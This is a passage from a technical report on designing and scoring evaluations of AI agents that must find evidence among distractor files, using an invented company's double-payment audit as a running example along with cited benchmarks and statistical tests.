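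The closest study is *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025), which gave agents openly harmful requests and added up to 200,000 tokens of meaningless padding to the prompt. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 percent to roughly 10 percent according to the abstract, or 40 percent according to the results section. Both models also became much worse at harmless tasks, so the changes may reflect confusion more than caution. The setup also differs from a document collection because an agent can't skip padding in its prompt the way it can leave a file unopened.

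The experiment could keep the same fraud files in Marlow's fraud folder and add 0, 10, 50 or 250 irrelevant files, with each larger set including the smaller ones. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) found no steady trend as it added near-duplicate items to web pages, and notes that extra items also change the layout and which candidate comes first. Marlow's evaluator should therefore randomize the file order and keep the number of search results per page fixed.

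In half of the runs, the instructions should ensure that the agent reads the fraud files. In most scenarios in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), an added sentence tells the agent to read the user's texts or emails, where a single record reveals a hazard. The sentence doesn't mention the hazard, and it is identical in a twin version that has no hazard. Marlow's agent could similarly be told to read the records of every supplier and every manager who approved a payment. In the twin folder, the addresses would differ, so any alarm would be false. The other half of the runs would omit the instruction, to measure how often agents miss the files on their own.

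| Result as the number of irrelevant files grows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Without the instruction, fewer agents open the fraud files | The noise hides the opportunity |
| With the instruction, fewer agents raise an alarm | The small folder prompted them to act, or they lose track of the facts in the large one |
| With the instruction, more agents raise an alarm and fewer mention a test | The small folder made them suspicious and held them back |
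| With the instruction, nothing changes | Neither effect is large, or the two cancel out |

The evaluator can separate the two explanations in the second row by asking each agent after the run who owns the supplier. An agent that answers correctly had not lost track of the facts. Judging each transcript's realism would help with the last row by showing whether the extra files made the test more convincing.

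The experiment would need about 200 runs at each folder size to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the alarm rate from 20 to 10 percent between two sizes. Lynch and colleagues used 20 runs per model, which they consider enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank models. The runs should also cover several invented companies with different kinds of misconduct, because a result from a single folder could be due to a peculiarity of that folder.

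## Comparing runs with and without distractors

Suppose an evaluator has 200 tasks like Marlow's, each with its own evidence and distractors, and an agent solves 148 of them. This 74 percent score doesn't show how much harm the distractors did, because the agent might have failed many of the other 52 tasks with the evidence alone. Some of the 148 successes may also be guesses. To check both, the evaluator has to rerun the tasks with parts of each folder removed or replaced.

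### Five conditions

| Condition | Files in the Marlow folder | What the condition helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 6 evidence files | Whether the agent can do the task when there is nothing to reject |
| Evidence plus random distractors | 6 evidence files, 34 ordinary and routine files, 20 files on unrelated subjects | The cost of having more to search and read, by comparison with evidence only |
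| Evidence plus hard negatives | The same 40 files, 20 hard negatives | The cost of resemblance to the evidence, by comparison with random distractors |
| Distractors only | 34 ordinary and routine files, 20 hard negatives | Whether the agent can reach the answer without evidence |
| No documents | None | Whether the agent knows or can guess the answer |

Each of the 20 unrelated files should match one of the 20 hard negatives in type and length. For example, a bank letter about the office lease could replace the April letter about Pell. If the hard negatives were longer, a lower score might come from the extra reading.

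The question, the tools and the step limit stay the same in every condition. The instructions should also let the agent reply, in every condition, that the files are not enough to answer the question. That reply is correct when the evidence is missing, but an evaluator who allowed it only then would be changing the instructions as well as the files.

### When the evidence is missing

If an agent names invoice T-311 when given only the distractors, a file may have leaked the answer, the agent may have known it already, or it may have guessed. The no-documents run helps to separate these explanations, because an agent that knows an answer can often give it without any files. An agent can't already know an invented invoice number, but models know a lot about the real world. In *LiveBrowseComp*, MiniMax M2.5 without tools answered 44.5 percent of a set of difficult research questions in at least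 one of four attempts.

Distractors can raise the score by supplying candidates for a guess, even if they don't leak the answer. The difference between the distractors-only score and the no-documents score may therefore not all be leakage. If Marlow's purchase orders and delivery notes mention 20 invoices, including the correct one, T-311, an agent that picks one at random will be right one time in 20. Without documents, it has no invoice numbers to pick from.

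Distractors can also lower the score. *LiveBrowseComp* reports a test in which six models searched the documents of *BrowseComp-Plus* with the evidence removed. Every model did worse than it had with no documents, and the average score fell from 26.1 percent to 6.2 percent. Subtracting the no-document score from the distractor score would give a leak rate of about minus 20 percent, which is meaningless, and some of the remaining 6.2 percent could still come from leaks.

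One possible reason for the fall is that models given irrelevant documents decline to answer instead of guessing. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave four models questions they had answered wrongly from memory, along with text that was probably on the right topic and about as long as the evidence, but did not contain the answer. Gemma declined to answer in 57.8 percent of these runs, compared with 8.5 percent of runs without documents. For Qwen3.5, the rates were 41.8 percent and 2.0 percent. The rate for gpt-oss hardly changed, and Nemotron almost never declined in either condition. The comparison is rough because the model's earlier wrong answer appeared in the conversation in every run without documents, but in only about three-quarters of the runs with them.

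A better method is to compare the two conditions task by task. The evaluator reruns the tasks that the agent solves when given only distractors but fails when given no documents. Unlike a lucky guess, which seldom recurs, a leak tends to produce the same answer from the same file. The evaluator can then find that file in the transcripts and read it.

### MUDDLE: separating resemblance from length

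Luo and colleagues designed *MUDDLE* to measure how much distractors hurt performance by resembling the relevant material, separately from how much they hurt it by adding length. They took its 270 human-written questions, which cover 85 documents, from an earlier benchmark, keeping only those that a reader can answer from text or tables. About half ask for a stated fact, and the rest require combining information from different parts of the document. The models receive all the text at once, so *MUDDLE* tests reading rather than searching.

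Its five conditions differ from the five above. One provides only the source document, two add hard negatives (two in one condition, four in the other), and two add random distractors in the same numbers. It has no run with only distractors or with no documents, although reviewers did consider whether each question could be answered from general knowledge.

For each question, Luo and colleagues drew four random distractors from a pool of 339 hard negatives, leaving out the source and the question's own hard negatives. The random distractors and the hard negatives therefore come from the same searches, went through the same leak checks and have the same range of lengths. The two-document versions use two of the same four documents, so moving from two to four only adds text.

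| Model | Source alone | 2 random | 2 hard negatives | 4 random | 4 hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.8% | 70.7% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 72.6% | 73.3% | 70.7% | 68.2% |

gpt-5-mini scored 3.0 points lower with hard negatives than with random distractors when there were two documents, and 4.1 points lower when there were four (8 and 11 questions, respectively). If resemblance had no effect, a difference this large would arise about 1.6 percent of the time (p = 0.016, pooling the two sizes). The other two models gave mixed results. gemini-3.5-flash did slightly better with hard negatives than with random distractors when there were four documents, and so did grok-4.3 when there were two. Averaged over all three models and both sizes, scores were only 1.4 points lower with hard negatives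 than with random distractors.

The scores for grok-4.3 show why the random condition is necessary. The model's accuracy fell by about 6 points when four hard negatives were added to the source (p = 0.026), but it also fell by 3.7 points when four random documents were added instead. More than half of the first drop may therefore come from the extra text rather than from the hard negatives in particular.

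With two distractors, the typical hard-negative version has fewer pages than the random version but 11 percent more characters. The extra text probably explains little of the 3.0-point gap between the two versions for gpt-5-mini. Going from two to four random documents added about 110,000 characters and lowered that model's score by 1.9 points. At the same rate, the 28,000 extra characters in the hard-negative version would lower it by about half a point. Luo and colleagues nevertheless caution that they cannot fully separate the effect of length from that of distractor type.

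Each condition also had only one run, and the position of the source document varies between conditions. For a given question, the source may come first among the hard negatives and last among the random documents. This should roughly even out over 270 questions, but it adds noise to differences of only a few points.

### Crossing evidence with distractors

In *MUDDLE* the evidence is always present. *From Evidence to Action* (October 2026), the study of refunds and similar jobs by Lin and colleagues, also tests the effect of distractors when some evidence is missing. It has 43 cases in which a record is withheld and the agent should investigate and then not act. Each also has an original version, in which the records support a single correct action. Three agents received the relevant records for each version in a package, either alone or with irrelevant records added, which makes four combinations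 of version and package.

| Model | Extra look-ups, original evidence | Extra look-ups, record withheld | Change in acting, original evidence | Change in acting, record withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.65 | 1.02 | −2.3 points | +4.7 points |
| GLM | 0.67 | 1.19 | −2.4 points | +4.8 points |
| Qwen | 0.33 | 1.02 | 0.0 points | +9.3 points |

Each figure is the difference between runs with and without the added records. All the increases in look-ups are statistically distinguishable from zero except Qwen's with the original evidence. The counts cover the whole run, including look-ups after the agent acted, so the extra look-ups were not necessarily careful checks before a decision.

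The crossed design matters because the agent should act in the original cases but not in the withheld ones. If distractors simply made an agent reluctant to act, an evaluator who tested only the withheld cases would see fewer unsupported actions and might conclude that the agent had become more careful. Testing the original cases as well would show that the agent was also failing to make refunds it should have made.

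With the record withheld, the estimates point the other way, towards slightly more unsupported actions, but none of the three changes is distinguishable from zero. The largest, Qwen's 9.3 points, is a net difference of four cases. The agents did respond to the evidence itself. In a related comparison, withholding the decisive record reduced how often they acted by 37 to 45 points.

### A paired analysis

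Suppose the agent that solved 148 of the 200 tasks with hard negatives solves 160 when given only the evidence. Because it attempted the same tasks in both conditions, the evaluator can compare the results task by task, as *DRNOISE* does for runs with and without its misleading document.

| | Solved with distractors | Failed with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved with evidence only** | 140 | 20 |
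| **Failed with evidence only** | 8 | 32 |

With distractors, the agent failed 20 tasks that it passed without them and passed 8 that it failed without them, a net loss of 12 tasks, or 6 points. It failed another 32 tasks in both conditions, so the distractors cannot be the only reason for most of its 52 failures in the distractor run.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the drop. It ignores the 172 tasks with the same result in both conditions, because they do not favour either one. If distractors made no difference, each of the other 28 tasks would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact version of the test adds up the probabilities of 8 or fewer gains in 28 tosses and doubles the total, to allow for an equally uneven result in the other direction:

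p = 2 × [C(28, 0) + C(28, 1) + … + C(28, 8)] / 2^28 ≈ 0.036.

A split at least this uneven would therefore occur by chance about 3.6 percent of the time. That is below the usual 5 percent threshold, but the size of the drop is uncertain, with an approximate 95 percent confidence interval of 1 to 11 points.

Pairing makes a large difference here. If the evaluator had used 200 tasks for one condition and a different 200 for the other, scores of 80 and 74 percent would give a p-value of about 0.15, and the gap might exist only because one set of tasks was harder.

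The number of changed tasks matters as much as the net drop. The same 6-point drop would give a p of about 0.0005 if the agent had lost 12 tasks and gained none, but about 0.18 if it had lost 40 and gained 28. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the two overall scores, so a report should also include the numbers of tasks lost and gained.

The exact test also gives false alarms less often than its threshold allows. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013), Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake calculated its false-alarm rate in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. At a threshold of 5 percent, the rate was never above 3.7 percent. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the exact result observed, here 8 gains in 28. This lowers the p-value from 0.036 to 0.024, and in their scenarios the false-alarm rate stayed below 5 percent. The evaluator should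 choose between the two versions before seeing the results.

### Repeating the runs

Ordinary variation between runs is a more likely explanation for the 8 tasks the agent gained than any help from the distractors. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks in each of 12 configurations. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Scores varied even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words.

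Small differences between runs can grow quickly. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then said it would "search for" a piece of code in one run and "check" the source code in the other. This led to different first searches, and only the second run solved the task.

The evaluator can measure this variation by running the evidence-only condition twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar "null test", which compares two samples from the same model under a condition known to have no true effect. Suppose both evidence-only runs solve 160 tasks, but the results differ on 22 tasks, with 11 lost and 11 gained in the second run. Many of the 28 changes in the original comparison were probably unrelated to distractors too. The net loss of 12 is still a fair estimate of the harm, but it would be wrong to report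 that distractors made the agent fail 20 tasks.

For the same reason, the evaluator should not test distractors only on the 160 tasks that the agent solved in its first evidence-only run. Some of those successes were lucky, and the agent's score on these tasks starts at 100 percent, so luck can only lower it in a second run. In this example, the agent solved 140 of the 160 with distractors, an apparent loss of 12.5 percent, but it would lose 11 of the 160, or 6.9 percent, in a repeat run without distractors.

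A better approach is to run every task several times in each condition. If the agent solves a task in four of five runs with evidence only and in two of five with distractors, the difference for that task is 40 percentage points. The evaluator then averages the 200 differences. McNemar's test no longer applies, because each task's result is now the share of runs solved instead of a single success or failure. One alternative is the bootstrap, in which a program draws 200 tasks at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. Doing this thousands of times shows how much the average depends on which tasks were in the set.

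A statistical test that treated five runs of 200 tasks as 1,000 separate tasks would exaggerate the certainty of the result. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) averages three runs of each case before comparing 200 cases, then separately compares the runs' overall scores. The second comparison is useful because one model's average score ranged from 0.245 to 0.636 between runs.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect the evaluator wants to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation, an evaluator needs nine runs per agent for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point difference, and 36 for a 1-point difference. Their figures come from 500 tasks. With 200 tasks, the random variation in a score is about 1.6 times as large, so the same formula gives three runs per condition for a 6-point drop and more than 20 for a 2-point drop.

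*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes the noise in a model's answers from the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the noise in the answers. On a set of 164 coding problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable without pairing. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. Detecting smaller differences requires more tasks.

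### How extra documents affect searching and stopping

Adding files to an agent's folder also changes what its search tool returns. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) searches Wikipedia with BM25, a common method that gives more weight to rare search terms and adjusts for text length. If all of Marlow's remittance slips contain the word "remittance", it appears in four of the six evidence files but in only seven of the full 60. The word therefore gets more weight in the full folder, which may change how the same query ranks the evidence files relative to each other. If the tool returns five results at a time, hard negatives can also push evidence off the list.

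A lower score with hard negatives may therefore come from the search tool rather than the agent's judgement. If the evaluation is meant to measure how well the whole system works with a cluttered folder, the effect on search belongs in the result. To study judgement alone, the evaluator has to check whether the search returned each evidence file and whether the agent opened it, or give the agent the files directly.

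Pagadala and colleagues tested two ways of helping search agents, using two agents and about 25 questions each. When they put a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results, the agents often did not open it. Putting the decisive passage directly into the agents' instructions worked much better, raising accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron compared with a neutral passage. In a separate comparison, returning 20 results per search instead of five increased the share of answer documents found by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance.

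Extra files also make it harder for an agent to decide when to stop. With evidence only, Marlow's agent runs out of files after six. With 60, it has to judge when it has read enough, even after it finds one piece of evidence. *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026) measured when agents read irrelevant text in runs that eventually reached evidence. An agent using BM25 had seen on average 42 percent of its irrelevant text by the time it first received any evidence, so it read more than half of that text afterwards. An agent with finer-grained access to the documents had seen 69 percent by that point.

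This extra reading can make an agent fail by using up its steps. Twenty steps are plenty for six files but may be too few for 60, and an agent that runs out has not necessarily relied on a distractor. Even with the decisive passage in its instructions, Nemotron used up its searches and returned no answer in 19 of 51 runs. The evaluator should therefore count wrong answers, refusals and runs that reached the limit separately, and check whether a higher limit reduces the gap between runs with and without distractors.

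The comparison also needs a rule for technical failures. Lin and colleagues treated runs that failed for technical reasons as missing and compared only the cases completed in both conditions. That makes sense for a network error, which has nothing to do with the documents. But if the added files make the input too long for the model, the distractors caused the failure, and it should count against the agent's score with distractors.

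## Scoring whether the agent relied on the right documents

Comparing runs with and without distractors shows how much the distractors lower an agent's overall performance, but not which files misled it. To find that out, the evaluator has to check the transcript for how the agent used individual files and decide which uses of a distractor count as errors.

### Retrieved, opened, cited and acted on

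A distractor can affect an agent at four levels, shown here for the April bank letter about Pell.

| Level | What happens | Is it an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | The letter appears in the search results | No |
| Opened | The agent reads the letter | No, but it takes time |
| Cited | The agent lists the letter as a source | Yes, unless the agent cites it only to rule it out |
| Acted on | The agent reports the payments to Pell | Yes |

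A search for "paid twice" ought to return the letter, so the agent makes no mistake by retrieving it or by opening it to check the date. *ITER* (2026), a method for training search tools on records of what agents read, also allows for this. After each visit to a document, it uses a model to judge from the agent's reasoning whether the document contributed anything useful. An evaluator can use a similar judge to separate the files an agent opened and dismissed from those it used. The number of distractors opened is still worth reporting as a measure of efficiency, since an agent that reads all 54 before answering would be slow and expensive in a larger folder.

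An agent can also lose evidence at any level. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 with the best search tool retrieved 79 percent of the evidence documents but cited only 62 percent. *ScholarGym* (2026), a test of literature searches, calculates precision and recall twice, once for the papers the search returned and once for those the agent kept. It also counts the correct papers that the agent found and then discarded. According to *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents that run experiments to reach a diagnosis usually encounter the evidence that would settle the question, but often fail to act on that evidence.

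The difference between retrieving a document and opening it depends on the search tool. In Chen and colleagues' main setup, an agent could read the start of each document in the search results and cite it without opening it. When GPT-4.1 could also open full documents, it ran about ten searches per question but opened fewer than two documents. An evaluator who counted only opened documents would miss most of what that agent read.

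An agent may cite a file only to rule it out, so Marlow's evaluator can ask for two lists, one of files that support the answer and one of files the agent considered and rejected. Only files on the first list count as relied on. Because the agent writes both lists itself, the evaluator also needs to check them against what the agent did.

### The formulas and a worked example

Suppose a folder holds *E* evidence files and *D* distractors, and the agent cites *e* of the evidence files and *d* of the distractors as support. Then:

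- evidence precision = *e* / (*e* + *d*)
- evidence recall = *e* / *E*
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- distractor uptake = *d* / *D*

F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are high.

Suppose Marlow's agent cites eight files. Five are evidence, and the other three are the April letter and the two Ostrey slips. Its precision is 5/8 (0.63), its recall is 5/6 (0.83), and its F1 is 0.71. Its distractor uptake is 3/54 (5.6 percent).

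These scores give every evidence file equal weight, even though some files matter more than others. An agent that misses one of the Corvane slips can still learn from the credit note that Corvane reversed the second payment for C-908, but an agent that misses the credit note will probably report C-908 as a double payment. Recall is 0.83 in both cases, so the evaluator should also record which file the agent missed.

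Citation precision is undefined for an answer with no citations, because the formula divides zero by zero. Evaluators usually leave such answers out of the average, which can inflate the score of an agent that seldom cites. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a basic search tool retrieved 22.8 percent of the evidence, yet its citation recall was 31.4 percent. An agent can hardly cite more evidence than it retrieved, so the recall figure evidently covers only the 53.9 percent of answers with citations. The share of answers without citations therefore belongs next to the precision score.

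Precision also depends on the labels. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long documents that often repeat a fact, for example in a chart and in the text. In one benchmark, 28 percent of the questions they checked had an unlabelled passage or image that supplied a required fact by itself. When they gave credit for such copies, one system rose from 20th to 4th among 91, and another fell from 10th to 21st. Rankings based on citations may therefore be more sensitive to missing labels than the rankings of search systems discussed earlier.

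### Why precision depends on the number of distractors

Suppose an agent always cites five of the six evidence files and has a 2 percent chance of citing each distractor. It will cite an average of 1.08 distractors if there are 54 and 10.8 if there are 540.

| Distractors | Evidence files cited | Distractors cited, on average | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 5 | 1.08 | 5 / 6.08 = 0.82 |
| 540 | 5 | 10.8 | 5 / 15.8 = 0.32 |

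The agent is equally good at rejecting distractors in both folders, but its precision falls by more than half. (These figures divide one average by another. If the evaluator calculated precision for each task and then averaged, the results would be slightly higher, about 0.84 and 0.33.)

Precision scores from folders of different sizes are therefore not comparable. Suppose a second agent also cites five evidence files, but its folder has only 18 distractors and its uptake is 5 percent. Its precision is 5/5.9, or 0.85, which looks better than the first agent's 0.82. To compare them fairly, the evaluator can convert both to the same number of distractors per evidence file, *k*:

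precision at ratio *k* = recall / (recall + uptake × *k*).

At nine distractors per evidence file, the first agent still scores 0.82, but the second scores only 0.65.

The conversion assumes that recall and uptake don't change as the folder grows, but they may. When Chen and colleagues enlarged their collection from about 100,000 to 9.8 million documents, the share of evidence in the top five results fell from 14.5 to 11.6 percent with one search system but rose from 1.2 to 2.2 percent with another. The converted score puts two agents on the same scale, but it can't be used to predict how either would do in a larger folder.

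Overall uptake has a similar weakness, because it depends on the mix of distractors. Suppose the first agent's 1.08 citations all come from the 20 hard negatives, and it never cites an ordinary file. Adding 486 canteen menus would reduce its uptake from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, which would look like a tenfold improvement in rejecting distractors even though the agent had not changed. Its precision would stay at 0.82.

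An evaluator should therefore publish the uptake for each kind of distractor, the number of each kind, and the precision at a stated ratio and mix. In the worked example, the overall uptake was only 5.6 percent, but the agent cited three of the four files from the wrong period (75 percent) and none of the other 50 distractors. The same result across many tasks would suggest a problem with dates.

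The same name can also refer to different scores. *DRBench* (2025), a test of research agents on business questions, defines "distractor avoidance" as one minus the share of distractor facts that appear in the agent's report, which measures uptake. *Dr-CiK* defines it as the share of cited documents that are not distractors, which measures precision. If both definitions counted files, the agent in the worked example would score 94 percent on the first and 63 percent on the second.

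An agent can also score high on the first definition without finding much relevant information, since even a blank report would avoid every distractor. *RIVO* reports that one agent avoided 99.9 percent of the distractors in *DRBench* but found only 5.2 percent of the relevant insights.

### Dr-CiK: which distractors agents cite

*Dr-CiK* measures how much agents rely on each kind of distractor in 279 forecasting tasks. In each task, an agent receives a series of past measurements, such as a household's hourly electricity use, and searches for documents that help predict the next values. The developers took 199 tasks from earlier forecasting datasets and hired experts to explain the patterns in 80 more series of real data. For each task, models then spread the useful facts over several documents, typically about 12, and wrote 25 distractors, five of each kind. One task is to predict new unemployment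 claims from a series that begins in 2022.

| Kind of distractor | Example |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant | A manual for submitting employment records |
| Off-variable | A report on enrolment in retraining programmes |
| Off-entity | A report on claims in a different registry |
| Off-window | An account of interest rates in 2015 and 2016 |
| Counterfactual history | A report that the low points in the series keep rising, so claims will pass 250,000 |

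In this report's terms, off-variable, off-entity and off-window documents are hard negatives. A counterfactual history is a misleading document because it contains a false account of past measurements and a wrong forecast based on that account.

All 10,342 documents are in one collection, so an agent can cite distractors from its own task or from another. The developers tested five systems: Codex, three other research agents, and a simple baseline that searches once. Codex cited 50.6 percent of the supporting documents, compared with 7.0 to 9.9 percent for the others. Of the documents Codex cited, 42.3 percent were not distractors, compared with 21.0 to 28.8 percent for the others. Codex ran on GPT-5.5 and the others on Gemini 3 Flash, so the difference may come from the models as much as from the way the agents search.

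The developers chose not to adjust the second score for how common distractors are. The 6,975 distractors make up about two-thirds of the collection, so an agent that cited documents from its own task at random would score roughly 33 percent. Codex scores only slightly higher.

The systems also cited different kinds of distractors. Two of the other agents and the baseline cited many from other tasks, which suggests that they matched documents by topic without checking which place or organization the documents described. Codex kept mostly to documents from the right task but cited many of that task's distractors. In the Marlow example, the first error would be citing another company's bank letter, and the second would be citing Marlow's own letter from April.

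Every system cited counterfactual histories more than any other kind, and Codex cited 78 percent of all those in the collection, or nearly four of the five per task. They are harder to reject because they conflict only with the numbers, while an agent can reject the other kinds by checking a name, a date or a topic. To reject the report about rising low points, for example, the agent has to look at the series and see that the low points rise and fall. Agents may also cite counterfactual histories more because they offer an explanation and a forecast, while an irrelevant manual contains little that anyone would cite in a forecast. The fact that an agent rarely cites irrelevant documents is therefore weak evidence of good judgement.

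*Dr-CiK* counts a cited distractor against the agent even if the agent cited it only to dismiss it, because the forecasting model still receives it. This rule made little difference, since the developers found only 11 such cases among the 4,002 distractors Codex cited. But an agent can also cite a distractor without relying on it or dismissing it. In a task about one house's electricity use, Codex used two of its 18 findings just to note that documents disagreed about the trend, and left the disagreement for the forecasting model to resolve.

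The same task shows that an agent can cite the right document and still leave out details from it. One supporting document stated that the house was fully occupied from 1:00 a.m. on October 13, but Codex reported only the date. Others specified 169 hourly readings of low use, but Codex mentioned low use without the number. Across all tasks, Codex recovered 50.6 percent of the supporting documents but only 27.9 percent of the supporting facts.

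The forecasts show the effect at the fourth level, acting on the documents. With no documents, a Gemini model had an average forecast error of 0.341. The original background information reduced this to 0.253. Codex's findings barely changed it (0.336), and those of the other four systems raised it to between 0.566 and 0.649. These results combine the effects of distractors and missing evidence. In a smaller test, removing the false and unsupported claims from Codex's findings gave about half the improvement that the correct evidence would have given.

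### When a correct answer hides the wrong source

An agent can rely on a distractor and still give the correct answer. Suppose the withdrawn payment procedure in Marlow's folder counts any two equal payments to one supplier as a duplicate, unless the supplier has returned one of them. An agent using this definition would find the equal payments to Tarn and Corvane, exclude Corvane because of the credit note, look up the invoice number and correctly report T-311. In another quarter, if Marlow paid a supplier the same amount for two separate invoices, the agent would wrongly report a duplicate.

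Citations do not reliably show which documents an agent relied on, because it may cite a document it did not use. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a small language model questions with five passages each and had it cite one passage per sentence. They then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and ran the question again. On three Wikipedia-based question sets, the citation moved to the altered passage in 9 to 15 percent of cases, although the original source was still there. Three agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better overall.

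In one example, the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of the plot summary of a Batman cartoon featuring the Joker. The model then cited this unrelated summary for the claim that Ledger played the Joker in a film, instead of citing an article that stated the fact in full. The added fragment arguably gives the claim some support, but less than the article does.

The study also shows why an unedited run is necessary for comparison. In one version, the researchers chose passages that the model was already citing for another sentence, so the citation rate before they altered the passages was 100 percent. The rate afterwards was 79 to 90 percent, which would look like a very strong effect without the unedited run.

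### Removing a document and running the task again

A better way to check whether an agent used a document is to remove it and run the task again. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) did this with three agents that answered questions by exploring a network of linked facts. Removing the items each agent had cited lowered accuracy from 72–80 percent to 32–40 percent. Accuracy was 76–84 percent when the same number of uncited items were removed at random, so the cited items contained information that mattered.

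Even the random removals changed the agents' output about a third of the time, so one changed answer is weak evidence that the agent relied on the missing file. The evaluator should repeat the runs and compare them with runs in which a similar, uncited file is missing. Removing items the agents had visited but not cited also lowered accuracy, by 8 to 12 points. That is only two or three answers out of 25, but it suggests that the evaluator should also test files the agent opened but did not cite.

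If a fact appears in several files, removing one of them may not reveal that the agent relied on the fact. Yuan and colleagues first hid the labelled source of a fact and then hid every copy they knew of. Depending on the model, 41 to 56 percent of correct answers stayed correct after the first step but not after the second, which shows that they depended on the fact. The researchers also note that neither step can show which copy the model had read.

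The effect of removing a distractor depends on whether the agent's answer was wrong or right. If the agent wrongly reports Pell, but stops doing so when the April letter is removed, it almost certainly relied on the letter. If the agent correctly reports T-311 after using the withdrawn procedure, removing the procedure may not change the answer, because the agent can reach the same answer using the definition in the question.

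In that case, editing the file is better than removing it. The evaluator could change the withdrawn procedure so that it counts only payments above €5,000. The correct answer would still be T-311, because the question has its own definition. But an agent that followed the procedure would conclude there was no double payment, since the payments to Tarn were €4,180 each. The edited file should go only into this follow-up test, so that it does not affect the original scores.

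### Tasks with nothing to find

An agent that always reports a double payment would do well in a test where every folder contains one. To measure false alarms, the evaluator needs folders with nothing to report.

Marlow's evaluator can make two kinds of folder. In the first, the evidence is complete but shows that no double payment took place. The evaluator includes the Corvane credit note, as before, and changes the second Tarn slip so that it names invoice T-318. The register still shows two equal payments to Tarn, but they are now for different invoices, so the correct answer is that Marlow paid no supplier twice. The second kind is the distractors-only folder described earlier, where the correct answer is that the files are not enough to decide.

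Precision and recall work for the first kind because the folder contains evidence. In the second kind, there is no evidence to recall, and citing any file as support gives a precision of zero. Distractor uptake is meaningful for both. The false-alarm rate is the share of such tasks in which the agent reports a double payment anyway.

*Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested the second situation with 557 questions. The researchers ran each question once with a full index of Wikipedia and once without the articles that held the answer. Without those articles, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 15.6 percent of the questions in one set and 40.7 percent in the other. Claude Opus 5.5 declined at most 2 percent. It answered about 41 percent correctly from memory and got about half wrong, although the automatic scoring probably counted some correct answers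 as wrong. Across the agents, 65 percent of the wrong answers repeated words from an irrelevant passage returned by the search. Some of these matches may be coincidence, but they suggest that agents often take an answer from a distractor when they find nothing better.

The search tool has to behave the same way whether or not the answer is there to find. In that experiment, it always returned the full number of passages, so a short list could not reveal that the answer was missing. Some agents respond strongly to such signals. When the tool instead returned a message that it had found no reliable results, Haiku and two Qwen models declined to answer 84 percent of the time on average, up from 24 percent.

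The evaluator also has to confirm that the evidence is gone. *MuninAI* (2026), a research assistant for scientific groups, is tested on the same questions with a full collection of papers and with a copy that lacks the 49 source papers. Before every run, its developers check that the source papers are present in the full collection and absent from the copy, because a single remaining paper could make a question answerable.

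A few such tasks are not enough to estimate the false-alarm rate. If an agent raises no false alarms in 20 folders, its true rate could still be as high as 17 percent. With none in 100 folders, the upper limit is about 4 percent.

The share of folders with nothing to find affects the results in the same way as the number of distractors. Suppose an agent detects 90 percent of real double payments and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the folders without one. If half the folders in the test contain a double payment, 90 percent of its alarms will be correct. But if only 20 of every 1,000 quarters in real use contain one, the agent will find 18 of them and raise 98 false alarms, so about 16 percent of its alarms will be correct.

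## Telling a hard distractor from a faulty one

If many agents rely on the same distractor, they may share a weakness, or the item may be faulty. The question could be ambiguous, the answer key could be wrong, or the distractor could be real evidence that nobody labelled as such. Checks before testing will not catch every fault, but the test results can help to find the rest. Examiners have long used students' answers in this way to learn which wrong options in a multiple-choice question work as intended.

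### Distractor analysis in examinations

A functional distractor, as Haladyna and Downing describe it in *Functional Distractors* (1988), is a plausible wrong answer that attracts weaker students more than stronger ones. Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009), in *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, checked 1,542 distractors from nursing tests in Hong Kong for both properties. A distractor failed on plausibility if fewer than 5 percent of students chose it, which is the usual threshold. For the second property, the researchers compared the 27 percent of students with the highest total scores and the 27 percent with the lowest:

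discrimination = share of the top group choosing the option − share of the bottom group choosing it.

The result should be positive for the correct option and negative for a distractor. Only 52.2 percent of the distractors passed both tests, and 10.2 percent were never chosen.

The 5 percent threshold is only a convention. In *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations*, 68.3 percent of 2,948 distractors were chosen by fewer than 5 percent of students, but only 31.5 percent were chosen by fewer than 1 percent. The threshold is also hard to meet on easy questions. If 92 percent of students answer correctly, at most one of three distractors can reach 5 percent.

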